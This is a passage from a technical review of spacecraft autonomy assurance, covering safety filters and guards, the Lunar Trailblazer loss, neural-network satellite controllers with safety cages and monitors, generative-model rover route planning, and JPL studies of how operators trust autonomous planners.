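where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the margin changes and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. If every command satisfies this condition, the margin after time $t$ is at least $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which is never negative. The filter picks the command closest to the one the controller wanted, $u_{\text{des}}$:

$$\min_u \; (u-u_{\text{des}})^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\gamma h(x).$$

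For the approaching spacecraft, ignoring the reaction time, a suitable margin is the distance $d$ minus the stopping distance:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If $u$ is the acceleration towards the target, the distance shrinks at a rate $v$ and the speed grows at a rate $u$, so $\dot{h} = -v - vu/a$. The condition then becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $\gamma$ set to 0.1 per second, the filter would do the following at 0.2 m/s:

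| Distance | Margin $h$ | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 m | Any command, including full acceleration |
| 4 m | 2 m | Coasting or braking |
| 3 m | 1 m | Braking at 0.005 m/s² or more |
| 2 m | 0 m | Full braking only |

A switching guard with the same information would do nothing until 2 m and then brake fully. The filter acts earlier but more gently, and a larger $\gamma$ would make it act later.

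The proof holds only if the spacecraft can brake as hard as the formula assumes. At 2 m, no command would satisfy the condition for a spacecraft with weak thrusters. The proof also treats time as continuous, but a guard that runs once a second lets the spacecraft move 0.2 m between checks. Engineers can allow for both problems with larger margins.

### Evidence from aircraft and spacecraft

Some of the best evidence for runtime assurance comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which has protected F-16 fighter pilots since 2014. It predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and, if so, rolls it level and pulls up. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above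 the ground.

The system's reported reliability is 98%. This is valuable for a pilot who would otherwise die, but less impressive as the only protection against an unreliable controller. If a controller steered towards the ground on one flight in 100 and the system failed in 2% of those cases, the aircraft would crash about once in 5,000 flights.

Engineers have since extended the filtering approach to a real aircraft. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes control barrier functions on VISTA, an F-16 modified for flight research. Much of the work on spacecraft is still in simulation. Meinert, Stadler and colleagues simulated a spacecraft with a robotic arm catching a tumbling satellite in *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (2026). Separate filters for movement, orientation and the arm kept the spacecraft inside a cone-shaped approach corridor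 and prevented the arm from hitting the spacecraft itself. Meinert and colleagues report safe operation at various tumbling rates in Monte Carlo runs, but these runs cannot reveal sensor problems that the simulator does not model.

In a CubeSat trial published in 2026, Hobbs and colleagues tested a monitor alongside the neural-network controller in orbit, but they left the analysis of their guard's performance to a later paper. Older missions give some indirect support, since EO-1's planner and Curiosity's driving software both operated behind simple guards for years. These records don't show how often a guard prevented a loss, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

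### Lunar Trailblazer

Safeguards can also endanger a healthy vehicle. Lunar Trailblazer, a NASA probe built to map water on the Moon, launched on 26 February 2025 and lost contact the next day. The mission cost $72 million, according to NPR (2026). NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the loss to many erroneous fault responses combined with a mistake in pointing the solar panels.

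| Protection | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Check for excessive voltage | Its threshold was too low, so it tripped four times without a real overvoltage |
| Safe mode | A sign error turned the panels away from the Sun |
| Response to excessive voltage | It failed to stop the safe-mode sequence, and the two sets of panel commands collided, which restarted the computer |
| Response to faults between the computer and the power unit | It caused unnecessary power resets |
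| Limit on restarts | The spacecraft reached it and had no further response to try |

Operators corrected the panels' direction, but they didn't save the correction in memory that survived a reset, so each reset turned the panels away from the Sun again. Resets also left the radio in the wrong configuration. For four hours, the team could detect the spacecraft's signal and had the corrections ready, but the radio could not accept commands. When the radio started correctly, the battery ran out within five minutes. NASA's board thought the team could have recovered from any one of these problems with enough time.

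The failures were in thresholds, fixed values and short sequences, which are simple functions that engineers tend to trust, rather than in a complicated planner. A power specialist had worked out the correct voltage threshold, but it never reached the flight software. The project also never tested the panel pointing from end to end with the final software, although it had listed this test as mandatory. An earlier test had shown the two panels rotating in opposite directions, and engineers closed the issue with a note that the software accounted for it.

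The Lunar Trailblazer mission is strong evidence against adding safeguards one at a time. Its builder had not examined how the spacecraft's sequences would behave when they ran at the same time, and two separate parts of the design could each put the spacecraft into a safe state. Giving one function the final decision would have removed some of the conflicts, and testing the fault responses in pairs could have exposed others. NASA's board recommended that a low-cost mission that accepts more risk elsewhere make sure its fault protection can reduce some of that risk.

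Guards are difficult to combine even when each one works alone. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted area, a simple arrangement avoids the ground first and may cross the boundary. An integrated guard can search for a manoeuvre that avoids both. Hobbs and colleagues say that integration gives better solutions but takes much more time and money. Filters can enforce several limits at once, as long as some command satisfies them all.

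### Bad measurements and needless trips

A guard that uses the same sensors as the controller can make the same mistakes, as DART's collision check did. An independent sensor is the best remedy, but it adds weight and cost. Checking that the data are still arriving and physically plausible is a cheaper remedy. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because bad data could make it steer the aircraft into the ground.

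A guard that switches itself off when a sensor fails is sensible when a pilot is flying. An autonomous spacecraft approaching another has nobody to take over, so losing the guard may leave it on a collision course. Engineers have to choose a response that is safe without the failed sensor, such as backing away along a path planned in advance, and decide how long the vehicle can rely on its last good measurement.

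Needless trips also waste mission time. A monitor that checks once a second and gives a false alarm in one check out of a million would trip about every 12 days. At 56 hours per recovery, the mission would lose about a sixth of its time. Requiring several bad readings in a row would prevent most random false alarms, but not those caused by a wrong threshold like Lunar Trailblazer's, because every reading would be on the wrong side of it.

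The designers of the F-16's collision-avoidance system put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions. Researchers had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they became uncomfortable, and concluded that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. Spacecraft operators might do the same with a safety system that kept cancelling observations.

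Acting late leaves less room for error, so a project has to weigh the harm from a false alarm against the harm from a missed danger. A rover that stops unnecessarily loses part of a sol, which is far less serious than tipping over. During a spacecraft's only pass by a comet, a false alarm could make the whole mission fail, so a higher threshold for intervening may be worth the extra danger.

Where engineers place the guard also affects how often it intervenes. Hobbs and colleagues (2026) explain that a guard with access only to a spacecraft's waypoints cannot directly limit its speed or the turning force on it. The guard therefore has to leave wide margins and will sometimes intervene unnecessarily. A guard that can adjust the low-level commands needs smaller margins, but a company that sells only the planner may not have access to those commands.

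### Assuring the guard

Engineers also need evidence that the guard works, and a mistake in it may matter more than one in the planner because nothing else may catch it. The guard's main advantage is that it is small, so engineers can prove the stopping-distance rule on one page and test it at every combination of speed and distance that matters. They could not do this for an onboard planner.

Developers can sometimes verify the backup controller less thoroughly. For example, Hobbs and colleagues describe a guard that accepts a backup path only after checking that the whole path is safe. If the backup controller later fails to find a new path, the vehicle follows the last one that passed. The checker, the model of the vehicle and the path-following software must still be correct. For uncrewed aircraft, the standards organisation ASTM has published a runtime assurance standard that gives developers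 an agreed set of functions to build and check.

A proof of the guard covers only the limits that engineers wrote down. The stopping-distance rule, for example, would not prevent a spacecraft from using up its fuel or from firing its thrusters at the other vehicle while braking. After docking, the rule could also trigger a sudden retreat that might damage both vehicles. Engineers therefore need hazard analysis to decide which limits to enforce and when to disable them.

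Guards such as tilt and power limits can greatly reduce the evidence a team needs to trust a planner with the vehicle. But choosing the wrong rocks would not trigger these limits, so scientists still need evidence that the planner chooses well.

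## Evidence for neural networks and generative models

Engineers can put a guard around a neural network, as they can around a planner, but they still need evidence that the network performs its task. A neural network is a learned component, meaning its behaviour comes from training on data. It passes its input through layers of simple units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs score well on examples or in a simulator. Generative models, such as those behind chatbots, are very large networks that produce text, pictures or plans.

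### Why the usual evidence falls short

An engineer reviewing an ordinary driving program can find the line that forbids steep slopes and compare it with the requirement, but a trained network has no such line. One network that flew on a small German satellite in 2025 has 39 inputs, three layers of 64 units and three outputs, so its training had to set about 11,000 numbers. Although the network is tiny by current standards, no reviewer could say which of those numbers keep the satellite from spinning too fast.

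The program that runs a neural network is a short loop of multiplications and additions. Static analysis can show that the loop is sound, and a single test will execute every line, but both results would be the same if the weights were random. Proofs about the weights exist for some networks. In their CubeSat study, Hobbs and colleagues judge such proofs impractical for complex spacecraft control because they work only for small models and short periods.

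A network can also learn the wrong cue from its training data. If it learned to find rocks in pictures taken around noon, it may have learned to look for a short shadow beside each one. It could do very well on more noon pictures and then miss rocks in the evening, when shadows are longer. Engineers can make the same mistake when they write a rule by hand, but a colleague can read the rule, see that it relies on short shadows, and object.

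Controllers usually learn in a simulator, by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, and training makes the ones that earn a numerical reward more likely. This takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, so the simulator has to be fast, which usually means leaving out details. The network may then depend on a simplification, such as a motor that always responds at once.

### What the ECSS handbook asks for

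The fullest guidance for European missions is ECSS's *Machine learning handbook* (2024). It covers software in criticality categories B, C and D, so a network whose failure could kill someone is outside its scope. It concedes that the existing ECSS rules on software quality suit deterministic control programs and do not fit learning systems. Its main advice, roughly in the order a project would need it, is:

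1. Ask whether the problem needs learning at all. If equations already describe it, a conventional program is usually better.
2. Define the conditions in which the network will work, such as a range of lighting, and check that the data cover all of them, including the worst cases.
3. Divide the data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between candidate networks, and a test set to use only once, at the end.
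4. Start with the simplest model that might work, and compare it with human experts or existing software.
5. Test the chosen network on difficult subsets, noisy inputs, unfamiliar inputs and inputs that someone has altered to mislead it.
6. Either prove the properties that matter or put the network in a "safety cage", a form of runtime assurance.
7. After deployment, check whether the incoming data are drifting away from the test data.

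The handbook suggests reserving about 10% of a small data set for the final test, but only about 1% of a set with over a million examples. The formula for clean runs shows why the smaller share can be enough. With 10,000 pictures, a 10% test set has 1,000, and a test with no errors would put the error rate below about 0.3%. With a million pictures, a 1% test set has 10,000, and a test with no errors would lower that bound to about 0.03%.

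These bounds mean little if the test pictures resemble the training pictures too closely. A rover might photograph each rock ten times in quick succession. If engineers randomly put 80% of the pictures into the training set, the chance that all nine near-copies of a test picture fall outside that set is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million. The network could then pass the test by memorizing individual rocks. ECSS calls this data leakage, and the engineers could avoid it by keeping all ten pictures of each rock in the same set.

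An average score can also hide a weakness. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test pictures have long shadows, and the network fails on ten of those and on none of the others. Its accuracy is 99% overall but 50% on pictures with long shadows. At the Moon's south pole, nearly every picture would have them. The handbook therefore recommends separate scores for important subsets, such as dark scenes or the most dangerous hazards.

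Because a single input runs all of a neural network's code, researchers have proposed measuring how many of the network's units become active during testing. A high figure does not show that the tests were thorough, since two images could in principle activate every unit between them. The measure is more useful for detecting inadequate testing.

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data can produce different networks. Evidence therefore applies only to one set of weights, and a team that retrains the network has to test it again.

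Each project still decides how much of this advice to require. That may change, since the ECSS (2025) chart of documents lists a standard for machine-learning engineering, verification and validation. An ESA project intended as a step towards extending the handbook also applies a verification process to machine learning used for detecting anomalies in telemetry, navigating by camera and observing the Earth.

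### A network that turns a satellite

A team at the University of Würzburg followed part of this advice on InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that controls the satellite's three reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up, the satellite turns the other way. Once a second, the network reads the satellite's orientation, rotation, wheel speeds and surrounding magnetic field, and sets the torque on each wheel.

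The reward did much of the work of a specification. If the satellite is an angle $\theta$ from its target, the training software measured the error as

$$e = 1 - \cos\frac{\theta}{2}$$

and gave the highest reward when $e$ was below 0.000038, which corresponds to 1°. It gave a smaller reward for getting closer, and penalties for moving away and for rotating fast. To stop the network from relying on exact values, the team varied the simulated satellite. For example, its resistance to turning could differ by up to 15% on each axis. The last round of training took a billion steps of one simulated second each, or about 32 years of simulated flight.

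A late change in requirements showed how awkward this kind of specification can be. Before the first test in orbit, the mission limited the satellite's rotation to 20° per second, but the network had been trained without a limit. Engineers might have added a line of code to a conventional controller. The Würzburg team instead trained the network further, with a penalty for rotating faster than 10° per second. The team also had to penalise abrupt changes in the commands, in case the network learned to gain reward by jerking the wheels back and forth.

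#### What differed in orbit

The first test, on 30 October 2025, used the earlier version of the network. The network brought the satellite within 1° of its target after 114 seconds and held it there for the remaining four and a half minutes. Djebko and colleagues call this the first success of its kind. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) has also announced neural-network control of a satellite in orbit, but which came first does not affect the assurance.

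The real wheels behaved worse than the simulated ones. They could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and sometimes stuck near zero speed. Their speed readings occasionally jumped, in one case by about 185 rpm. Even after discovering these faults, the team left them out of the simulator to test whether the network could handle them.

The satellite settled in all seven successive manoeuvres on 17 December, but more slowly than in simulation. It took 44 to 96 seconds, with an average of 66, while simulations of the same manoeuvres averaged 34. Once it settled, its average error was no more than 0.13° on any axis, about the same as in simulation. It also settled in all six of a more varied set of manoeuvres two days earlier. If the 13 manoeuvres were independent, these results would put the failure rate below about 21%.

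The small errors recorded after a manoeuvre settled are partly a result of the team's definition of settling, which required the error to stay below 1° for 15 seconds. InnoCube also has no star tracker, and the team calculated its orientation by adding up gyroscope readings. A gyroscope that drifted by 0.02° per second would produce a real error of 1.2° within a minute, and neither the network nor the published results would show it. The experiment therefore tested how well the network controls the satellite's estimated orientation and did not establish how accurately the satellite points.

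InnoCube's conventional controller settled within 1° in only five of the same 13 manoeuvres. This is weak evidence for learning, because engineers had tuned that controller by hand for a mission that needed an accuracy no better than 17°, and Djebko and colleagues present it as a reference rather than a competitor. The equations for turning a satellite are also well known, so by the handbook's advice a conventional program deserves a serious attempt first. The team's case for learning is that conventional controllers take a long time to design and are sensitive to errors in the model.

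#### The safety cage

The team analysed how the controller could fail and how serious each failure would be, then built a safety cage of the type described in the ECSS handbook. The cage ran separately from the network. If the satellite or a wheel exceeded its limit, the cage would switch the network off and leave the satellite idle. Each experiment could last no more than 15 minutes.

Limits on wheel speed also restrict how fast the satellite can spin. If a satellite starts at rest and a wheel with moment of inertia $I_w$ accelerates from rest to a speed $\Omega$, the satellite turns at

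$$\omega = \frac{I_w}{I_s}\,\Omega,$$

where $I_s$ is the satellite's own moment of inertia. With InnoCube's published values, a limit of 1,500 rpm allows about 12° per second around one of the short axes. Around the long axis, where the satellite is much easier to turn, a limit of 700 rpm allows about 24° per second. That is above the 20° limit, so the cage also needed its direct check on rotation.

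Because the cage never intervened, the flights provide evidence that the network stayed within the limits but almost no evidence that the cage would have worked. The cage's response was simply to switch everything off, which is safe on InnoCube because it has solar panels on all four long sides and gains power even while tumbling. The same response could have drained the battery on Lunar Trailblazer, which needed its panels to face the Sun.

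### A network that chooses where to point

Hobbs and colleagues, most of whom work at the Aerospace Corporation in the United States, studied a CubeSat whose neural network chose a series of directions for the satellite to face. A conventional control system did the turning. A sensor had to stay pointed within 30° of a direction set by the mission and at least 45° from the Sun.

The team trained the network on a textbook model of the satellite and used the same model for most of its ground tests, including tests of combined conditions and adaptive stress testing. It then ran a more detailed simulation, followed by ten processor tests and eight hardware tests. The hardware tests added a copy of the satellite's attitude control board. In the processor tests, the team found the error in the pointing commands and also found that commands came too often for the satellite to settle between them,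 a problem that replaying recorded data would have missed.

In orbit, the Sun gradually approached the direction that the sensor was meant to face. The network turned the sensor away in time and kept it outside the forbidden zone, but after about 1,250 seconds the sensor was more than 30° from its target. Calling this a failure would be a little unfair. If the Sun is at an angle $s$ from the target, a sensor within 30° of the target can be at most $s + 30°$ from the Sun. To stay 45° from the Sun, it needs

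$$s + 30° \ge 45°, \quad\text{so}\quad s \ge 15°.$$

Once the Sun was within 15° of the target, no controller could have met both requirements, and protecting the sensor was the right choice. A more demanding test would measure how long the network met both requirements while that was still possible.

In the ground tests that the team reran after the flight, the predicted orientation was usually within 5° of the real one. The largest differences came just after big turns. This agreement looks better than InnoCube's, and the division of work may explain part of it:

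| | InnoCube | The CubeSat |
|---|---|---|
| What the network decides | The torque on each wheel | The direction to face |
| What deals with the wheels | The network | A conventional control system |
| Comparison with simulation | Similar final accuracy, but about twice as long to settle | Similar behaviour, with the largest differences after big turns |
| Published flight evidence | Several tests, including two sets of manoeuvres | One test |
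| Onboard limits | A safety cage that never intervened | Results left to a later paper |

A network that only chooses directions needs less information about how a sticky wheel behaves. Projects could therefore reduce the gap between simulation and flight by leaving low-level control to software that engineers already understand. They would lose some of the possible benefit, since the network could no longer learn to improve the wheels' performance.

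### A warning 350 seconds early

Hobbs and colleagues also tried a monitor called BetterNet, which estimates whether the network is about to perform badly. They ran the network in simulation, recorded the activity of its internal units, and fitted a statistical model that estimates the chance of meeting both requirements from this activity. A separate score measures how unusual the current situation is compared with those simulations. A high score means the monitor's predictions may be unreliable.

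They then applied the monitor to flight data, but do not say whether it also ran on board during the test. The performance it predicted began to fall at about 900 seconds, roughly 350 seconds before the sensor left its permitted range. The score for unusual situations stayed low, which was correct because the simulations had included similar encounters with the Sun.

An early warning like this could give a spacecraft time to postpone an observation or hand over to another controller. However, engineers can calculate the Sun's position long in advance, so a simple rule about its distance from the target could have given the same warning. The monitor would be more valuable if it could predict mistakes without such an obvious cause, but no such mistake occurred on this flight.

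A single correct warning also doesn't show how often a monitor raises false alarms. Suppose ten of 1,000 observations go wrong. A monitor that warns before 90% of the bad observations and 5% of the good ones would give nine useful warnings and about 50 false ones, so about five out of six warnings would be false. To estimate these rates for BetterNet, the team would need many more flights, including some in which the network performs well throughout.

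Both satellites used networks that were fully trained on Earth. Hobbs and colleagues expect that spacecraft may eventually train their own networks in flight, which would leave little chance to test the networks before using them. Assurance would then depend on monitors and guards much more than the evidence for either yet justifies. ECSS leaves onboard training out of its handbook because it considers such training unlikely in the near future.

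### Routes from a generative model

Generative models are much too large for a rover's main computer, but they can help people on Earth. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives, of 210 m on 8 December 2025 and 246 m on 10 December, that followed routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models.

Human planners normally study pictures and slope data and mark waypoints no more than about 100 m apart. For these drives, the model received the same kinds of data, including detailed pictures from orbit. It identified bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous route with waypoints. Responsibility for the drive was then divided as follows:

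| Decision | Who or what made it |
|---|---|
| The general route and its waypoints | The generative model, on Earth |
| Whether the commands would work with the flight software | Engineers, using a simulated copy of the rover |
| The exact path between waypoints | The rover's own navigation software |

The rover therefore still had to avoid rocks too small to see from orbit, as it would have on a route planned by a human. This also limits what the drives can show about the model. If a waypoint had led towards bad ground, the rover might have steered around it, and the drive would have counted as a success.

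Before sending the commands, engineers checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables in the simulated rover. That number measures how closely they watched the simulated drive, not how many conditions they tested. The check would be good at finding commands that the flight software could not accept, but less likely to find soft sand that the model had misclassified as firm ground, unless the simulator had better information about the sand than the model did. JPL says that human route planners contributed nothing to the route, but does not say how closely anyone reviewed it afterwards or whether the team rejected earlier attempts.

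Two successful drives show only that the failure rate is below 78%, so there is very little evidence that the model itself is reliable. This matters less than it would if the model ran on board, because engineers can examine each route before the rover follows it. They need to show only that their checks would catch a bad plan, not that the model always plans well. EO-1's team relied on the same advantage in 2003, when its planner still ran on the ground.

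Evidence about the model would become important if JPL wanted to reduce those checks. Vandi Verma, who works on Perseverance, hopes that such tools will support drives of a kilometre or more with less work for operators. A sensible next step would be to have the model plan hundreds of past drives and compare its routes with those of the human planners and with what the rovers found. The comparison would have to avoid data leakage, which is difficult because the generative model's training data may well have included published pictures and accounts of the same drives. A fairer test would use new ground, with the model and human planners each planning the route without seeing the other's answer.

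Such a trial should also record how long people spend checking the model's work. If a planner needs an hour to draw a route and 50 minutes to check the model's version, the model saves only ten minutes. JPL has not published figures for drawing or checking time, and both JPL and Anthropic have an interest in presenting the demonstration favourably.

### AstroForge's plan

AstroForge, a Californian company that wants to mine asteroids, plans to run its autonomy software, Solo, in shadow mode first and then have it fly a mission in 2027 without commands from the ground.

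The company has little flight experience to support this. It lost its first deep-space craft, Odin, in about March 2025. Its second, DeepSpace-2, weighs 200 kg and was complete by June 2026, Aerospace America reports. The craft is meant to swing around the Moon and travel for three to nine months to an asteroid thought to be metallic. Payload's *AstroForge Completes its DeepSpace-2 Spacecraft* reports a planned launch before the end of 2026, on the same rocket as the IM-3 lander and CADRE's rovers.

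AstroForge seems to have changed its methods after Odin. It published a debrief of the mission, and Kuper's *AstroForge advances deep space ambitions with new spacecraft design* reports that the company designed DeepSpace-2 from the outset to be easy to test and put the electronics into one self-contained unit. AstroForge's own announcement, *We Built the Spacecraft*, presents the finished vehicle as a sign that small private teams can now build interplanetary craft. That claim is about manufacturing and has no bearing on whether software can run the mission.

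AstroForge also says its spacecraft can operate for more than a week without ground contact, according to SatNow's *AstroForge Advances DeepSpace Bus for Commercial Deep Space Payload Missions*. A spacecraft could do this by following a timed list of commands while it coasts, so the claim is not evidence that it can make decisions. Shadow mode would be a reasonable start, although the software's decisions would not control the spacecraft. For the 2027 flight, AstroForge could let Solo work without commands but keep a receiver that accepts them, which DART lacked.

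## Studies of operators, scientists and reviewers

An onboard planner does little good if operators refuse to switch it on, and it can do harm if they stop checking its work. Most of the evidence about how ground teams would work with such software comes from JPL, which ran a project on the subject between fiscal years 2020 and 2023. JPL's own research programme funded the project, and its own staff did almost all of the work. *Operating Deep Space Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Rossi and colleagues, 2023) describes two years of the project. The test case was an imaginary mission that repeatedly flies past Neptune's moon Triton, from which a radio signal takes about four hours to reach Earth.

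### Goals in place of sequences

In a traditional command sequence, operators tell a spacecraft to sleep for two hours, wake up, warm an instrument and switch it on. With an onboard planner, they would instead state what they want. JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022) gives the example of asking for over 15 hours of magnetic measurements and, if the software detects a plume erupting from the surface, five observations of it. When the spacecraft runs out of storage for images, it skips further plume observations and takes more magnetic readings, and the operators find out afterwards.

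Castano and colleagues propose working like this:

1. Scientists and engineers enter their goals, priorities and conditions. They may ask for more than the spacecraft can do.
2. They estimate how much things could vary, such as how long a task takes or how long a plume lasts.
3. A simulator runs the plan thousands of times and groups similar outcomes.
4. The team looks at outcomes that come close to a limit or miss an important goal, adjusts the goals and simulates again.
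5. After the flyby, ground software reconstructs what the spacecraft did and finds the simulations that most resemble it.

The last step replaces a simpler check used for fixed sequences, in which operators compare the spacecraft's data with a single prediction. A planner can produce many acceptable results, so operators have to check whether the result fits the simulations of similar events. Suppose the battery ends a flyby at 55% charge, within the 40% to 90% range in which the simulations ended. If the charge never fell below 70% in the simulations with the same activities, the power engineer should still look for a fault.

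Operators may also have to interpret a lack of data. If the spacecraft reports no plumes on ten successive passes, Triton may have been quiet, or someone may have set the detector's threshold too high. Sending all the images home to check would take too much radio time. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2022), in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, suggest calculating how likely each explanation is. Say a plume is visible on 30% of passes, a correctly set detector finds 90% of plumes, and a badly set one finds 10%. The chance of ten passes without a detection is

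$$(1-0.27)^{10} \approx 0.04 \quad\text{or}\quad (1-0.03)^{10} \approx 0.74,$$

respectively. A team that initially saw a 5% chance of a bad setting should now put it at about 47%. But if plumes are visible on only 5% of passes, the answer is about 7%, and nobody knows the true frequency well.

### Two simulated missions

The project first tried mock-ups of its tools over three days with six people, four from JPL flight projects and two from the research team. A facilitator clicked through the screens for the participants, who had to plan observations of a newly discovered plume that might be gone by the next flyby. The researchers then made the simulated camera reset during the flyby, so the mission missed one of its more important targets.

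The participants generally completed their tasks, but they kept all the observations, ranked them and debated how likely each was to happen, whereas rover and spacecraft teams normally cut observations until the plan fits. Early, rough predictions led the participants to assume that the spacecraft could not observe all three plumes of interest. A later set of 10,000 simulations gave a 2% chance that it could. One scientist said that finding this out late could have meant "a lot of arguments and drama for nothing."

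With 10,000 runs, random sampling would change that 2% figure by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The assumptions behind the figure are much less certain, and some of the scientists found them somewhat arbitrary.

The chance that one scientist's observation would succeed fell from almost 100% to 70% when the team added a second observation that depended on autonomy. The mission would still gain on average if the two were equally valuable and the second had a better than 30% chance of success. The scientist nevertheless felt that the change had compromised the original observation, and the group discussed ways to relax the plan without using autonomy. The objection is understandable, since the scientist would bear the extra risk for someone else's benefit.

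A second simulation involved eight JPL scientists and operators, two flybys and several onboard faults. JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2022) describes the commanding side, which involved competing goals over two cycles of planning and analysis. JPL concluded that the tools helped users gain trust in the autonomy. Its published summaries do not include how many faults the participants found or how often they correctly explained the planner's choices, so it is hard to tell whether the additional trust was justified.

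### Working out what to ask for

Scientists may not know what they want when they are asked for goals. For *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten people who had worked on Curiosity, six of whom had also worked on Perseverance. Nine were from JPL, and each interview lasted 45 to 90 minutes. Scientists began with rough ideas and worked out what they wanted by learning what the rover could do and negotiating with colleagues. The missions created some of the jobs for coordinating these negotiations only months after operations began, when the need became apparent.

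Chan and colleagues criticise research on planning software for assuming that people can state their intent perfectly in advance. The JPL workflow partly addresses this problem, because teams can revise their goals after seeing the predicted outcomes. But the discussion has to end when they send the goals to the spacecraft. If the spacecraft has to choose between one long look at a new plume and two short looks at old ones, it may apply a ranking that scientists made with other choices in mind.

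Negotiation also helps people accept the result. One interviewee said the purpose of planning was to ensure that "everybody has had a voice." A scientist may more readily accept losing an observation when the decision is made in a meeting than when it is made by software.

Chan and colleagues expect operators to trust a system more if it assesses risks accurately, communicates them clearly and takes account of the wider mission. This is a reasonable interpretation of the interviews, but the researchers did not test such a system.

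### Calibrated trust

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability justifies. *Assured Autonomy* warns that people may refuse to use unreliable or opaque software, mistrust it or trust it too much.

Knowing the average reliability is not enough. Suppose a planner produces 100 plans, 80 for ordinary days and 20 for unusual ones. On ordinary days 95% are sound, but on unusual days only half are. An unsound plan costs the team 120 minutes, and a 20-minute check would catch it. If $r$ is the chance that a plan is sound, checking is worthwhile when

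$$120(1-r) > 20, \quad\text{or}\quad r < 83\%.$$

The average is 86%, so an operator who knows only the average will check nothing and lose 1,680 minutes to 14 unsound plans. An operator who checks only on unusual days will spend 400 minutes checking and lose 480 to the four unsound plans that go unchecked, for a total of 880 minutes.

Clear examples from space operations are scarce. The closest example of too little reliance is the limited reuse of AEGIS and AutoNav. Amini and colleagues complain that other missions do not regularly use such functions, even though they have been proven in flight and offer high value for little risk. The complaint is persuasive for AEGIS, because its mistakes do little harm. But Amini and colleagues do not name a mission that could have used AEGIS and rejected it through lack of trust, and many spacecraft have no instrument for it to aim.

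DART, which had no way to receive commands, is a case of too much reliance on autonomy by its designers rather than its operators.

Operators could also come to rely too much on a planner that works well. Castano and colleagues point out that a planner can hide a failing subsystem by planning around it. Suppose a rover has 800 watt-hours of energy each sol, of which required activities use 600 and optional ones use 200. If a fault reduces the supply by another 5 watt-hours each sol, the planner can drop optional activities for 40 sols while every required one succeeds. A fixed sequence that used the full 800 would run short on the first sol. Operators can notice such a fault by tracking the energy supply as well as the completed activities.

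### What people want explained

In JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2023), one of the findings is that "why" means different things to people in different roles. For the target that the spacecraft missed in the first simulation, the participants' comments and the design of the tools suggest questions like these:

| Role | Likely question | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | Would another ranking have saved my observation, and will there be another chance? | The odds under other rankings, and the next opportunity |
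| Instrument engineer | Why did the camera reset, and is it working now? | Camera data from before and after the reset |
| Power engineer | Did the battery behave normally, given what the spacecraft did? | Simulations with the same activities |
| Autonomy engineer | Did the planner follow its rules? | Each activity's priority, the order in which the planner placed them, and the constraints that ruled out other times |

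JPL recommends a new role, the autonomy engineer, for both planning and analysis. This person understands the planner and can explain its behaviour to colleagues, as the planner chair did on Perseverance. Chan and colleagues warn against making such a specialist a single point of failure, and want software that simplifies the job.

JPL found that autonomy does not directly affect many of the usual checks on a spacecraft's health and scientific data once the team has reconstructed what the spacecraft did. Explanations of what it did can be fairly simple. In the first simulation, the autonomy engineer did almost all the analysis with a timeline, a plot of resources and short error messages.

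People can also learn to trust software without explanations, according to a 2022 workshop summarised by AIAA, the American professional society for aerospace engineers. Participants thought that many accurate decisions, predictable behaviour or good training could be enough. This seems right for a rover that plans every sol. A spacecraft that passes Triton only occasionally would take years to build a comparable record, so explanations probably matter more there.

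An explanation can also repeat the planner's mistake. If the planner underestimates how much power the heaters need, its explanation for scheduling a drive may be that the battery would last the night. That explanation would accurately describe the planner's reasoning but still mislead the operator. Comparing the planner's predictions with measurements, as JPL's tools do, is a better way to find such errors.

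### Why a proposer may leave autonomy out

Amini and colleagues describe three institutional barriers to developing autonomy at NASA. Autonomy affects the whole vehicle, so NASA cannot develop it through small, separate investments. People at NASA see autonomy as a risk, partly because the agency has succeeded for decades without much of it. And the parts of NASA responsible for science, human exploration and technology have little direct incentive to plan the development of autonomy together.

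As a result, the people who take the risk often do not get the benefits. The first mission to fly a new planner has to develop and test it, and its managers have to answer for any failure. Later missions get a proven planner, and NASA may get cheaper operations. Amini and colleagues calculate that running NASA's science missions 20% more efficiently would have freed $480 million over ten years, but they assumed the 20% rather than measuring it.

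Scientists could gain unplanned observations, but a proposal may get little credit for them. Amini and colleagues give the example of Dragonfly, NASA's planned rotorcraft mission to Saturn's moon Titan. The mission could benefit from such observations, but they are not part of its baseline.

Suppose a proposal has a 25% chance of selection. Autonomy would increase the mission's science by 10%, but it would worry the panel enough to reduce that chance to 22%. The proposer's expected science would fall from 0.25 to $0.22 \times 1.1 = 0.242$ of a standard mission's. The proposer would therefore do better to leave autonomy out, even if NASA would prefer the more capable mission.

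Amini and colleagues want NASA to change this calculation by offering cost incentives and setting deadlines for planetary missions to use more autonomy. The AIAA workshop raised the related question of who should pay to make software general enough for several missions when the first mission does not need it to be.

### The case for caution

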